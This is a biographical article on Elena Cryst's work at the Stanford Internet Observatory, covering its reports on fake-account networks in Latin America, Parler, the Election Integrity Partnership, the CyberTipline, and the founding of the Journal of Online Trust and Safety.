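# Elena Cryst's career at the Stanford Internet Observatory

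## Cryst's posts at Stanford and what the Internet Observatory was

Elena Cryst has spent most of her career building and running research programs at Stanford University. In 2019 she joined the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), a new research and teaching program on the abuse of online services. She was its assistant director and later its deputy director. Her name is on several of SIO's reports, and she was the first managing editor of the academic journal SIO started in 2021. She now works at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), where her staff page, *Elena Cryst*, lists her as director of policy and society.

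### Education and earlier posts

Cryst has a bachelor's degree with honors in international relations and a master's degree in Latin American studies, both from Stanford, and an MBA from the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. A short biography by the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI), Stanford's institute for international studies, is the source for these details and the main source for her career before 2019. FSI evidently wrote it around the time she joined SIO, since it describes her as "returning" to the institute.

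The biography doesn't date her earlier posts, but it lists eight years of experience developing and managing programs, and counting back from 2019 gives 2011. InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of SIO, gives the same year for her arrival at Stanford, presumably as an employee. It also mentions an earlier research internship at the Carter Center, the nonprofit that former US president Jimmy Carter founded.

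Cryst held two posts at the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI) in those years. She was a research program associate at its Poverty, Violence and Governance Lab, and she created and managed the institute's student programs as student programs manager. She then moved to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) as director of programs. According to FSI, she made SIEPR's many research programs run more efficiently and launched a two-year predoctoral fellowship in economics.

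A predoctoral fellowship, or "predoc", is a full-time research job for people who have finished a bachelor's degree and are thinking about a PhD. At SIEPR, each fellow works on projects for one or two professors, learns quantitative skills, and can enroll in Stanford courses. The program gives professors more research capacity and lets fellows see academic economics up close before they commit several years to a PhD. SIEPR hopes that some of them will go on to work on economic policy.

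Neither Cryst's biography nor SIEPR's program page gives the launch date or the first fellows' outcomes. The best early evidence is a call for applications on Mladiinfo, a site that lists opportunities for young people, with a deadline of March 31, 2018. The fellowship offered tuition, health insurance and a living stipend. The stipend was $48,000 in 2017–2018, which suggests that the program already existed that academic year. Applicants needed a four-year degree in economics, statistics, applied mathematics or a related field, and experience with the statistical packages Stata and R. Fellows could take one graduate-level course a quarter. The minimum commitment was one year, but FSI describes a two-year program, so the second year may have been optional then.

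The program was still taking applications in January 2026, on broadly similar terms. Fellows work full-time with one or two professors and can take up to one course a quarter, and SIEPR pays for up to five units of coursework a year. SIEPR's *Predoctoral Research Fellow* directory page has 38 entries, each with its faculty mentors, who include the economists Nick Bloom, Matthew Gentzkow and Erik Brynjolfsson. Cryst started the program but left SIEPR in 2019, so other people deserve most of the credit for its present size.

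### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) in 2019. According to SIO's review of its first two years (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2021), it launched on June 6, 2019 with three people. By June 2021 it had a full-time team of ten and had worked with 76 student research assistants.

SIO described itself as a laboratory for studying abuse in current information technologies, with a focus on social media. It aimed to learn about abuse while it was happening, and to use the findings to teach future engineers and entrepreneurs and to propose policies. The name was a deliberate comparison with astronomy. Physicists and astronomers pool their resources to build instruments that no single researcher could afford, and SIO's founders thought internet researchers needed similar shared technical infrastructure.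 Part of the staff's work was therefore to build software for collecting and analyzing online material quickly.

The new program had many events to study. In its two-year review, the Stanford Internet Observatory listed an organized marketing campaign for "Plandemic", a conspiracy video about COVID-19; the manipulation of livestreams to spread fear during the Black Lives Matter protests; major powers' use of health diplomacy in poorer countries; and the 2020 US election, which ended in the attack on the Capitol.

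SIO was part of the Cyber Policy Center, which FSI and Stanford Law School ran jointly. The center's anniversary review, *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021), dates the center to the same month as SIO. Its founding co-directors, law professor Nathaniel Persily and computer scientist Dan Boneh, also served as SIO's faculty leads. The center opened with four programs. SIO was one, and the others covered democracy and the internet, geopolitics and technology, and norms and policies for the digital world. The center later added a program on platform regulation and the Social Media Lab, which studies the psychology of social media use. Within the center, SIO specialized in the abuse itself, studying who was doing it, by what methods, and on which services.

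The money came from foundations, investors and the federal government. In 2021 the Stanford Internet Observatory thanked four supporters by name:

- Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of the founder of Craigslist
- the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder
- the Charles Koch Foundation
- Felicis Ventures, a venture capital firm

InfluenceWatch also lists the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which provided seed funding in 2019 and another $350,000 in 2022, and the National Science Foundation, which awarded SIO $748,437 in 2021 as part of a five-year grant to study how disinformation spreads. The site labels Hewlett and Omidyar "left-of-center" and omits the Koch foundation, a libertarian donor, so its list makes SIO's funding look more one-sided than it was. The Cyber Policy Center's longer list of partners includes the Department of Defense, but it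 covers all of the center's programs and does not show that the department funded SIO's work.

When the Omidyar Network announced funding for SIO's journal in October 2022, it credited the program with 52 case studies, 10 peer-reviewed articles and more than 30 op-eds over three years. This mix is unusual for a university group because peer-reviewed articles were the smallest category. Much of what SIO published was meant for technology companies, journalists and officials who needed an answer within days or weeks. SIO also developed a course of study on trust and safety for computer science students, and later ran a consortium that produced 13 modules of teaching material on the subject that other universities could use.

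### Trust and safety, misinformation and disinformation

"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for preventing harm and abuse on online services, and the term also covers the academic study of that work. The *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*'s *About the Journal* defines the field to include both the harms that arise on online platforms and the policies, products and interventions used against them. Removing images of child abuse from a photo-sharing app is trust and safety work, and so is designing a spam filter.

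When SIO announced its journal in 2021, it listed seven priority topics. Misinformation and disinformation together made up one of them, alongside topics such as fraud, harassment, child exploitation, suicide and terrorism. Much of SIO's subject had nothing to do with politics, although it became known to the public mainly for its work on elections.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motive of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread to manipulate others. Someone who repeats the wrong election date because a neighbor got it wrong is spreading misinformation. If the neighbor made up the date to keep people from voting, the neighbor was spreading disinformation.

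Much of what SIO's researchers studied does not fit these definitions well. Shelby Grossman, a research scholar at SIO, gave an example in an interview with Stanford Politics, a student magazine. Her team had worked with Facebook on a network of pages linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman. During an election in Mozambique, the pages praised the ruling party and its record on stability. Such praise is opinion, and nobody can prove it false. Grossman objected that the people behind the pages hid who they were and had ties to another country.

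Cryst also described a case that combined both kinds of deceit. She said the Saudi government had created Twitter accounts in the names of exiled members of Qatar's ruling family and used them to spread rumors of a coup in Qatar.

The speaker's identity also affects what a platform can do. Renée DiResta, SIO's research manager, told Stanford Politics that a company can remove a foreign government's fake account under its rules against inauthentic behavior, whatever the account posts. If an influential American expresses the same opinion under their own name, those rules don't apply, and the company faces a question of free expression. She thought most of the false stories about the 2020 election had come from influential Americans posting under their own names. Studying those stories took SIO into a much more contested area than exposing foreign networks had.

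The researchers also did not claim to know how much these operations mattered. Samantha Bradshaw, a postdoctoral fellow at SIO, said in the same interview that there was still no good evidence of how Russia's 2016 campaign had affected the vote. It is very hard to connect a post someone saw with how they later voted, because so many other things influence that decision. SIO could document who ran an operation and what they posted with far more confidence than it could estimate the effect.

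### Cryst's titles and her colleagues

*Announcing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, which the Stanford Internet Observatory published in July 2021, identifies Cryst as assistant director and names her the journal's initial managing editor. The journal's opening editorial, *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* (Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, October 26, 2021), also lists her as "the Assistant Director" in its author note. She may have held the title before July 2021.

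By October 2022 she was deputy director, the title the Omidyar Network used when it quoted her in announcing its support for the journal. Her title therefore changed sometime in the year between the editorial and that announcement. InfluenceWatch still listed her as deputy director in November 2023.

An undated staff list from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center gives Cryst's title as assistant director of SIO. The similar title of associate director belongs on that list to David Havasy, who handled operations for the whole center, and to Sunny Xun Liu of the Social Media Lab.

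The staff list gives only titles, and Cryst's biography covers the experience she brought to SIO but not her duties there. Neither shows how she and Stamos divided the daily running of the program. She managed the journal at its start and co-wrote its first editorial. She also spoke for SIO in the Omidyar announcement, saying the money would let it keep its research on internet abuse timely and open to all readers. The center's list puts her under "Staff" rather than "Core Faculty and Researchers", but this is weak evidence that she did no research, because SIO's chief technical officer is also under "Staff".

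That list has fourteen people with SIO titles, five of them fellows of one kind or another. Four colleagues, along with Hancock from the Social Media Lab, matter most for an account of Cryst's work:

- **Alex Stamos** founded SIO and was its director.
- **Renée DiResta** was its research manager. DiResta describes her work there as covering influence operations, election rumors, state propaganda, child safety and the effects of generative AI.
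- **David Thiel** was its chief technical officer and one of the five authors of the journal's opening editorial.
- **Shelby Grossman** was a research scholar who studied disinformation campaigns in Africa and the Middle East, and she co-edited the journal.
- **Jeff Hancock**, a professor of communication and the founding director of the Social Media Lab, co-edited the journal with Stamos and Grossman.

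InfluenceWatch reports that Hancock and Persily became co-directors of SIO in January 2023, but the Stanford announcement it cites is about the Cyber Policy Center, SIO's parent body.

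## Reports on fake accounts, Parler and the 2020 election

Cryst is an author of at least eight SIO reports from April 2020 to April 2024, and a contributor to a ninth, on the 2020 US election. Six of the eight are about takedowns, in which a platform removes a network of accounts at once. She is first author of five of those six, all about Latin America, the subject of her master's degree. A first author usually does the most work, though the author lists don't show who did what.

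### How researchers study a takedown

When a platform's investigators find a network that breaks its rules, they often give outside researchers some of the data before announcing the removal. This early access matters a great deal because once the accounts are gone, outsiders can see the posts only if somebody saved copies. The lead time varies. Facebook shared part of a Jordanian network on June 23, 2021, 15 days before it announced the removal, according to *My Heart Loves the Army* (Grossman, Cryst and colleagues, 2021). Twitter gave SIO data on eight takedowns in September 2021 and published the data that December, according to *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2021).

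Facebook usually removes networks of accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for working together while misleading people about who runs the accounts. It removed the Jordanian network because the people behind it, some of them associated with the Jordanian military, had misled users about who they were. The network's posts praised the king and the army, which Facebook allows.

The researchers then look for their own evidence of who ran the accounts. A platform can check private records, such as login locations, but outsiders rely mostly on public information. The researchers compare when pages first appeared, which countries their managers were in, and the names and photos on the profiles. They also search public records for contracts and employers. If this evidence leads to the same people the platform named, the case against them is stronger, but the test is not fully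 independent because the platform chose which accounts the researchers started from.

### "Bolivarian Factions" and CLS Strategies

On August 31, 2020, Facebook removed 55 Facebook accounts, 42 Pages and 36 Instagram accounts that it attributed to CLS Strategies, a communications firm in Washington, DC. The network focused on Venezuela, Bolivia and Mexico. Facebook had shared part of the network with researchers on August 26. Cryst, Ponce de León and colleagues published their analysis, *Bolivarian Factions* (2020), on September 4.

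Cryst's co-authors were Esteban Ponce de León, Daniel Suárez Pérez and Shelby Perkins. Ponce de León worked at the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation. Stanford's repository lists David Thiel as a contributor, but FSI's publication page lists him as a fifth author.

Sludge (2020), a news site that covers money in politics, reported that the network had run $3.6 million worth of ads and that this was the first time Facebook had removed a US firm's accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior. Its account totals (46 accounts, 41 Pages and 24 Instagram accounts) are lower than Facebook's, possibly because it counted only the part the researchers received.

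A Facebook Page is a public profile for an organization or cause, and several people can manage it. Facebook discloses when a Page was created and which countries its managers are in. Researchers routinely use this information, as in DFRLab's *Facebook takes down Iranian assets, some targeting Latin American audiences*. Eleven of the removed Pages were about Bolivia. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *A US PR Firm Steps Into Contested Elections*, all eleven were created in February 2020, and each had four managers in the United States, one in Venezuela and one in Bolivia.

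The same team almost certainly ran all eleven Pages, since it is very unlikely that eleven Pages from the same month would have that mix of managers by chance. But Facebook gives only the managers' countries, so this evidence alone can't identify the team.

The link to CLS comes from the user accounts. The researchers found fake and duplicate accounts under the same names, and many of the removed accounts shared names with CLS employees. Six profiles matched the names and photos of staff on the firm's website and appeared to be those employees' real accounts. These six profiles, together with Facebook's own attribution, make it unlikely that someone copied employees' identities to frame the firm, but they don't show what any one of the six employees did.

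CEPR, a left-leaning Washington think tank, put the number at six to eight in *Why a DC Public Relations Firm Pretended to Be Bolivian on Facebook*. It added that CLS removed seven staff profiles from its website around the same time, but cautioned that nobody had confirmed that all seven were involved.

CLS had disclosed a contract with the Bolivian government for strategic communications advice on the country's 2020 elections and work to strengthen democracy and human rights. The Pages favored the government, which was therefore a client of the firm, but the contract doesn't establish whether the government ordered the Pages, paid for them or even knew about them.

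The government denied asking for anything of the kind. In *Bolivia says it hired U.S. lobbying firm linked by Facebook to fake news* (2020), a Reuters story carried by Stabroek News, it said it had hired CLS in December 2019 to lobby for international support. It said CLS had introduced Bolivian officials to members of the US executive branch and Congress, and that it had requested no other service. The disclosed contract appears broader because it includes advice on an election, but that is very different from ordering fake Pages.

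Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, resigned in November 2019 amid protests over an election that international auditors said showed signs of fraud. Jeanine Áñez, a conservative senator, became interim president and later entered the next presidential race. The Bolivia Pages mostly supported Áñez and attacked Morales. One of them, Bolificado, imitated a fact-checking service. It put a "Fake News" label on a tweet from the news agency Agencia de Noticias Fides about a story that the agency and the fact-checker ChequeaBolivia had rated true.

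The Venezuelan accounts supported opponents of President Nicolás Maduro. In January 2019, the Instagram account @FrenteLibreVzla posted a video about how the opposition leader Juan Guaidó would lead the country to freedom. Although its name suggests a follower of the late president Hugo Chávez, a Page called Fan Chavista spread Donald Trump's statements in support of Guaidó. The opposition split in 2020, and the accounts turned from Guaidó to other figures, which is why the report's title refers to "factions". According to Sludge, the largest share of the material targeted Venezuela. The Bolivian contract can't explain this part of the network, so who paid for it remains unknown.

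Timberg and Dwoskin (2020) covered the report in the *Washington Post* on the day it came out. Their story, *Washington firm ran fake Facebook accounts in Venezuela, Bolivia and Mexico*, noted that the researchers did not find the accounts working in tandem to amplify content artificially. However, African News Agency's *Bolivia hires U.S. lobbying firm accused of fake news by Facebook* quotes Facebook as saying that CLS used fake profiles to amplify its own material, including mock local news outlets and civic groups. Both may be right, because Facebook had the whole network and the researchers had only part of it. But the outside evidence supports the claim of hidden common control much better than the claim of artificial amplification.

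Prohibido Olvidar ("forbidden to forget"), a Page mostly about the fraud allegations against Morales, had 524 likes and 595 followers, a tiny following for a national election. More people than that probably saw the network's material, since ads also reach people who don't follow a Page.

CLS's chief executive, Bob Chlopak, told the *Post* that the firm's past work in Latin America "was funded and directed by clients inside each country", and that it was therefore wrong to call it foreign. His objection to that label has some force, because Facebook's policy on foreign interference covers deceptive networks that act on behalf of a foreign entity, and a Bolivian client is not foreign to Bolivia. But it does not explain the fake profiles or the imitation fact-checker. Cryst and her co-authors argue instead that public relations firms break the platforms' rules when they operate across borders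 and don't tell users where they come from or why they are posting.

Chlopak's statement is also hard to reconcile with the Bolivian government's. If a client inside Bolivia paid for the Pages and the government asked only for lobbying, then either CLS had another Bolivian client or one of the two accounts is incomplete. CLS said it had hired a law firm to investigate and had put the head of its Latin American practice on leave. CEPR reports that CLS later deleted this statement.

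### Other takedown reports

Cryst's other Latin American reports used data from Twitter. They are useful mainly where the researchers' findings did not quite fit Twitter's explanation.

The earliest report, *#VivaJOH o #FueraJOH* (Cryst and García-Camargo 2020), examined more than 3,000 accounts that Twitter removed in April 2020 and attributed to the social media manager of Honduran President Juan Orlando Hernández. It found that they included accounts for the government's own television station and for presidential initiatives. Others belonged to self-described artists, writers and feminists who mostly criticized Hernández, which is odd for accounts attributed to his own social media manager.

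Six months later Twitter removed 526 accounts that it linked to youth organizations with ties to the Cuban government. The accounts had posted 4.8 million tweets, or roughly 9,100 each, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Cuba, the Internet Research Agency*. Cryst and Perkins (2020) reported in *DeZurdaTeam* that several of the main accounts were already back and that hundreds more were using the network's hashtag in their profiles.

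The clearest disagreement with Twitter came in December 2021, over 277 accounts that Twitter described as one political spam operation for Maduro's government that might have paid people to take part. In *Maduro's Menagerie*, Cryst, Schechter and colleagues (2021) thought the accounts were four or five separate groups, located in Venezuela, Colombia and Mexico. The groups had little in common beyond popular hashtags, mentions of the same public figures and similar kinds of rule-breaking. The researchers could not verify a direct link to any scheme that paid for tweets, although the Venezuelan accounts behaved as earlier reporting on such schemes had described.

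On the same day, Twitter announced the removal of 276 accounts with ties to Mexico. In *Seeing Double*, Cryst, Gallagher and Thiel (2021) found that the accounts supported President Andrés Manuel López Obrador and Grupo Salinas, a conglomerate owned by one of his allies. Some defended the company's decision to keep its stores open during the COVID-19 lockdown. *Seeing Double* found no clear ties to candidates or races in Mexico's 2021 midterm elections, and most of the activity had taken place earlier, in 2019 and 2020.

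### The Parler report

SIO also studied Parler, a social network founded in 2018 that had promised its users not to remove anything. Parler presented itself as a free-speech alternative to Facebook and Twitter and attracted many supporters of Donald Trump. SIO's researchers became interested in it while tracking false claims about the 2020 election. *Contours and Controversies of Parler*, published on January 28, 2021, presents their findings. Cryst is the last of its four authors, after Thiel, DiResta and Grossman.

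By then Parler was offline. Some people who stormed the US Capitol on January 6 had used it to plan, and Amazon stopped hosting it on January 10, citing its lack of moderation. The paper uses three datasets. The user profiles show Parler as it stood on January 9.

Those profiles suggest that Parler had 802 moderators for about 13 million users, or roughly one for every 16,000, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Parler's First 13 Million Users*. Parler did moderate, contrary to its marketing, but its policies had this small staff act mainly on user complaints instead of looking for violations themselves, and few users will report a threat when most of their community approves of it.

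Many of the most active accounts posted automatically, for instance by copying every new item from a website's RSS feed, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people were talking there. The researchers also found networks of fake accounts, which advertised Trump coin scams and profiles on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content.

Parler's membership grew in jumps, some after political events in the United States and others after larger platforms labeled or removed posts by prominent people, including Trump. Several jumps included users from Brazil and Saudi Arabia, as well as Japanese-language accounts that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. The researchers thought these users were largely reacting to stricter moderation on Twitter.

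That explanation is plausible, but the timing varied by country. *The International Embrace of Parler by Right-Wing and Populist Parties* (Chrobak, 2021) places the Brazilian influx months before the US election, so the election can't have caused it. Saudi users joined even earlier. In June 2019, Israel Hayom's *Frustrated by Twitter censorship some 200000 Saudis join pro Trump social network* described new arrivals who complained of censorship and posted under #Twexit. What prompted these well-documented complaints is less certain, because Twitter declined to say whether it had taken any new action against Saudi accounts.

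### The Election Integrity Partnership

SIO's work on Parler grew out of the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a research coalition of SIO, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics firm Graphika, and DFRLab. The idea came from four students whom SIO had funded to intern at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems. They noticed that no part of the government was responsible for monitoring and correcting false claims about voting, especially claims by Americans. The coalition formed on July 26, 2020, 100 days before the election.

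The main source for what it did is the Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021). The partners used a ticket system, much like a company's help desk. Each suspicious claim or event got a ticket, which could cover one post or hundreds of links, and the ticket then passed through three levels of staff:

1. Junior analysts saved the material, decided whether it was within the project's scope, and looked for an existing fact-check.
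2. Senior analysts traced where the claim had started and how it had spread, and checked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement.
3. Managers from the four organizations decided whether to alert a platform, contact election officials, publish something, or keep watching.

One ticket began on October 13, when a civil society group reported a Facebook post whose well-meant voting advice was wrong for some places. A junior analyst found the same text on other accounts and platforms. A senior analyst then alerted Facebook and Twitter, and a manager alerted the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that passes information to election officials. The ticket stayed open until the platforms replied.

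The project covered only four kinds of content. Candidates' characters and policies were out of scope, however false the claim. A ticket could belong to more than one category:

| Category | What it covers | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Delegitimization | False or misleading claims that cast doubt on the result | 72% |
| Procedural interference | Wrong information about how or when to vote | 21% |
| Participation interference | Intimidation, or claims that put people off voting | 15% |
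| Fraud | Encouraging people to cheat, such as offers to buy votes | 5 tickets |

The last category, "fraud," covered only content that urged people to commit fraud, so a false story that somebody had stolen ballots counted as delegitimization.

The analysts processed 639 in-scope tickets between September 3 and November 19, including 142 on Election Day. Less than 1% involved foreign interference. The partners concluded that many stories began with ordinary people's posts about real incidents or honest worries. Influential right-leaning accounts then combined these into the larger story of a stolen election.

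The 72% figure is the share of tickets about the election result, not the share of all false election claims, because analysts paid more attention to swing states and could search Twitter more easily than Parler. Not every ticket was a proven falsehood, since analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of them. The rest included claims too obscure for fact-checkers to cover and others that nobody could readily verify. The coding was reasonably careful. Two people classified every ticket and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed about 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

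The platforms did not always follow the researchers' suggestions. On December 7 the team checked 4,832 links from the tickets and found that 21% had a warning label, 13% were gone, 1% were hidden behind a warning, and 65% showed no visible action. These numbers are approximate because the team couldn't tell whether a platform or the poster had deleted something, or whether a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people.

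Election officials could also submit reports, and CIS supplied 16% of the tickets. This channel between officials, researchers and companies later became the subject of lawsuits and congressional inquiries.

*The Long Fuse* lists Cryst as one of 50 contributors under SIO, with no task beside her name. But its chapter on the partnership's structure names her first among four people who led SIO's team, with DiResta, Thiel and Stamos. The chapter calls her assistant director in the edition of June 15, 2021, a month before the journal announcement that gives her the same title. Isabella García-Camargo, a graduate student who had worked with Cryst on the Honduras report, managed the project across all four organizations. It is unclear whether Cryst was one of the managers who approved alerts to platforms.

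### The CyberTipline report

Cryst also wrote a report with Grossman, Pfefferkorn and six others on the CyberTipline, the US system through which online platforms report child sexual exploitation. A nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs it and passes reports to the police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, published in April 2024, credited the CyberTipline with the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers, but found that many people thought it was falling short of its potential after 26 years.

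The researchers interviewed 66 people from the police, NCMEC and the platforms. Part of the problem is that a company can be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse material. Grossman explained in a wire story in The Star, *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline before AI makes it worse* (2024), that companies therefore also report borderline images, including some that police think clearly show adults. One fairly easy remedy in the report is for platforms to label widely shared memes, so that investigators can tell them apart from cases that need a closer look.

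AI-generated images could add greatly to the number of reports. Stamos, who co-wrote the report, warned in Newser's *Child Sex Abuse Tip Line May Soon Be Flooded by AI* that the cracks in the system would become "chasms" once AI was producing new abuse material. Investigators, who already struggled to sort their backlog, would then also have to work out which images showed a real child in danger. Some improvements began soon after the report came out. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several by the end of July, though Pfefferkorn was also a co-author of the report and not a neutral judge.

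## Starting the Journal of Online Trust and Safety

SIO published most of its reports quickly and without peer review. In 2021 it started a journal for more formal research on the same subjects, with Cryst as managing editor. The journal is the best-documented example of her work building programs, because its founding plans, issue dates and review times are public.

### Why SIO wanted a journal

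When the Stanford Internet Observatory announced the journal in July 2021, it said that much of the newest research on online harm had no suitable journal. The work was spread over computer science, law, psychology, criminology and several other fields. Most of the 25 founding editorial board members were academics, but others came from Graphika, the investigative group Bellingcat, and the Trust & Safety Professional Association.

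Cryst, Grossman, Hancock, Stamos and Thiel set out the fuller argument in the opening editorial that October. They stress that people who cause harm online are "often using products the way they are designed to work". Someone who sends a violent threat through a messaging app, for example, is using the app as designed, and the harm is in the content. Fixing software flaws, the usual work of computer security, would not help the person who receives the threat.

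The phrase "trust and safety" comes from online shopping. eBay used it in a 1999 press release for a program that included escrow and customer support. In 2002, the company put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team that looked for fraud before buyers' money reached sellers.

In the editorial, Cryst and colleagues argue that only some of the field's topics fall within an academic discipline. Even for those topics, people doing trust and safety work at small platforms often can't get the research, because subscriptions are expensive and outsiders don't know where to look. Large platforms have their own research teams but rarely publish their findings. Cryst and colleagues hoped that large companies would share their findings in the journal and that smaller ones would benefit.

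A free journal solves the problem of cost, and collecting scattered topics in one place makes papers easier to find. The hope that large platforms would publish their research is the weakest part of the argument. A shortage of journals is probably not the main reason companies don't publish, since evidence of harm on their own services can lead to lawsuits and bad press. Some company employees have written for the journal, including two from Zoom who wrote a guide to building a trust and safety team in a year, and Sarah Shirazyan of Meta, who wrote about consulting academics and civil society groups on content policy. Judging by their titles, both papers describe how a company works rather than how much harm happens on its service. In 2026 the journal still described much of the platforms' research as "rarely made public".

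### How the journal chooses papers

The journal charges neither authors nor readers. Peer review is double-anonymous, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Commentaries go to the editorial board instead of peer reviewers.

Authors can first send a letter of inquiry of up to 500 words, which lets the editors judge whether a paper fits before anyone spends months on it. According to the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Submissions* page, the letter must describe the research question, the data and the analysis, and say what data the authors could release for others to check. Manuscripts have no length limit, and a first submission can be a PDF or Word file with any layout and citation style. The founders also set fixed deadlines and publication dates to keep reviews from taking too long, and they planned to launch each issue with a livestream where the editors would interview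 authors.

The July announcement listed seven priority topics, including encryption. The October editorial left encryption off the list but kept the other six, and it included encrypted services among the places where those six kinds of abuse happen.

The journal publishes unusually detailed figures on its selection process. For the spring 2026 issue, it received 23 letters or submissions, which led to 14 full manuscripts. The editors sent seven to reviewers and accepted all seven, so they made every rejection themselves, before peer review. This saves reviewers' time, as the founders intended, but it makes selection depend heavily on the judgment of a few people. One issue is a small sample, and reviewers may have turned down papers for other issues.

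Authors waited five days on average for a reply to a letter of inquiry. Papers that went to reviewers took 77 days to get a first decision and 144 days to reach acceptance. The journal's general figure for a first decision is lower, about 36 days, probably because it includes papers that the editors reject quickly. SIO published its own reports much faster. For example, *Bolivarian Factions* came out nine days after Facebook shared its data.

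### Cryst as managing editor

Hancock, Stamos and Grossman were the first co-editors. SIO's announcement lists Cryst as managing editor but doesn't describe her duties. A managing editor usually handles the schedule and correspondence while the editors choose the papers. Cryst's name comes first on the opening editorial because its five authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much of it she wrote.

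SIO called Cryst the "initial" managing editor, so it may have expected someone else to take over. A later masthead lists two managing editors, Ronald Robertson and David Thiel, both of SIO. Grossman and Hancock are still co-editors, Stamos has moved to the editorial board, and Cryst is not listed. The masthead is undated, but it lists Riana Pfefferkorn at Stanford HAI, and she was still at SIO in September 2023, so it is probably from after that month. Cryst could have handed over the job at any time between the first issue and that masthead.

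### The first issue

The first issue came out on October 28, 2021. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *The first issue of the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* (2021) lists seven articles, on subjects including anti-Asian hate speech during the pandemic, fact-checking by crowds of ordinary people, and perceptual hashing, a technique for recognizing a copy of a harmful image even if it has been slightly altered.

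Five of the seven articles in the first issue had at least one author who was a co-editor or editorial board member. New journals often rely on their founders for early papers, but this makes the issue weak evidence of demand from outside the founders' circle.

Cryst wrote *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries* with Borge, Cosgrove and three others. The article examined how often suicide-related searches led to harmful pages and how often they brought up a prevention hotline. In March 2021 the team ran ten searches in English and ten in Spanish on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and collected the first 20 results each time, for a total of 1,200. They counted a page as harmful if it encouraged suicide or discussed methods.

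| Search engine | Harmful results | Searches that showed a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 7% | 55% |
| DuckDuckGo | 19% | 10% |
| Bing | 22% | 35% |

Spanish searches brought up fewer harmful pages on Bing and DuckDuckGo, which surprised the researchers. They suspected the reason was that there was less Spanish material online, not better filtering. Only 13% of Spanish searches showed a hotline, compared with 53% of English ones. One search that expressed despair without mentioning suicide never produced a hotline on any engine in either language. The researchers concluded that the engines probably relied on simple keywords.

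The differences between the engines are large, but the 1,200 results come from only 60 searches, so different search terms could have changed the numbers substantially. Two people checked each page, and a page counted as harmful if either of them objected, which also raised the harmful share. But the researchers defined harm narrowly and excluded pages meant to keep people safe, even if those pages gave dangerous facts.

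The authors did most of the coding themselves because they didn't want student assistants to feel pressured to look at such material. Nobody was allowed to spend more than 30 seconds on a page.

The article is a good example of what the founders wanted. Its authors came from psychiatry, behavioral science and internet research, and a search company could act on its findings directly. It also shows how small the founding group was, since Cryst and Grossman also edited the journal. The article thanks two anonymous reviewers but doesn't explain how the journal handled that conflict of interest.

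### The Omidyar gift

On October 28, 2022, exactly a year after the first issue, the Omidyar Network (2022) announced a gift to SIO for the journal but did not state the amount. The money was to help SIO publish the journal quarterly for two years and bring in more authors and research from outside the United States and the European Union.

Cryst's statement in the announcement, one of her few public quotations, was about "ensuring this work remains open access and timely". She did not mention the plans for quarterly issues or more international authors.

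The Journal of Online Trust and Safety did not become a quarterly. Its *Archives* list five issues in the two years after the announcement, when a quarterly would have published eight. It has never published more than three in a calendar year. SIO was losing staff during part of that time, which probably made it harder to publish more often.

In late 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used Omidyar money to start a pilot program of research grants. Its *Call for Proposals* offered to fund six to ten projects on online safety in regions outside North America and Western Europe. Each grant was worth up to $15,000, according to Mukherjee, Elswah and Abidin (2026) in *Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal on the same regions.

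That special issue came out in September 2026, and its editors found it hard to fill. They received 59 abstracts about 27 countries, invited 31 full papers, got 23 and published eight. Many of the most rigorous submissions came from researchers who worked or had trained at universities in richer countries. The editors also published their call for papers only in English, which they thought kept many people away. None of the 11 submissions on content moderation made it into the issue, mainly because the researchers had little access to platforms' data. Grants and a free journal don't solve that problem, because the platforms decide who gets the data.

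### The Trust and Safety Research Conference

SIO partnered with the Trust & Safety Foundation to hold the first Trust and Safety Research Conference at Stanford on September 29 and 30, 2022. Both days sold out. Early tickets cost $100 for academics and civil society groups, while people from industry paid up to $500, according to The Stanford Daily's *Conference aims to make trust and safety hot topics in computer science* (2022). Stamos told the Daily that SIO wanted to make trust and safety a legitimate academic topic. He said computer scientists had once looked down on security too, but that trust and safety couldn't wait 15 years for acceptance.

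The conference gives the journal's authors an audience. At the first one, authors presented ten papers from the journal across two panels. Since then, anyone with a paper in the annual proceedings issue has been guaranteed a speaking slot, although most speakers have no paper in the journal. In the first year, everything outside the main stage was off the record, so company employees could speak more freely than they could in print.

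Cryst moderated a main-stage panel that year called "What is the Responsibility of Trust & Safety?", according to the agenda of the Trust and Safety Research Conference (2022). The Stanford Daily quoted three of the panelists:

- Del Harvey, who had run trust and safety at Twitter, thought it was unrealistic to hope for one benevolent body that would make all the decisions for companies.
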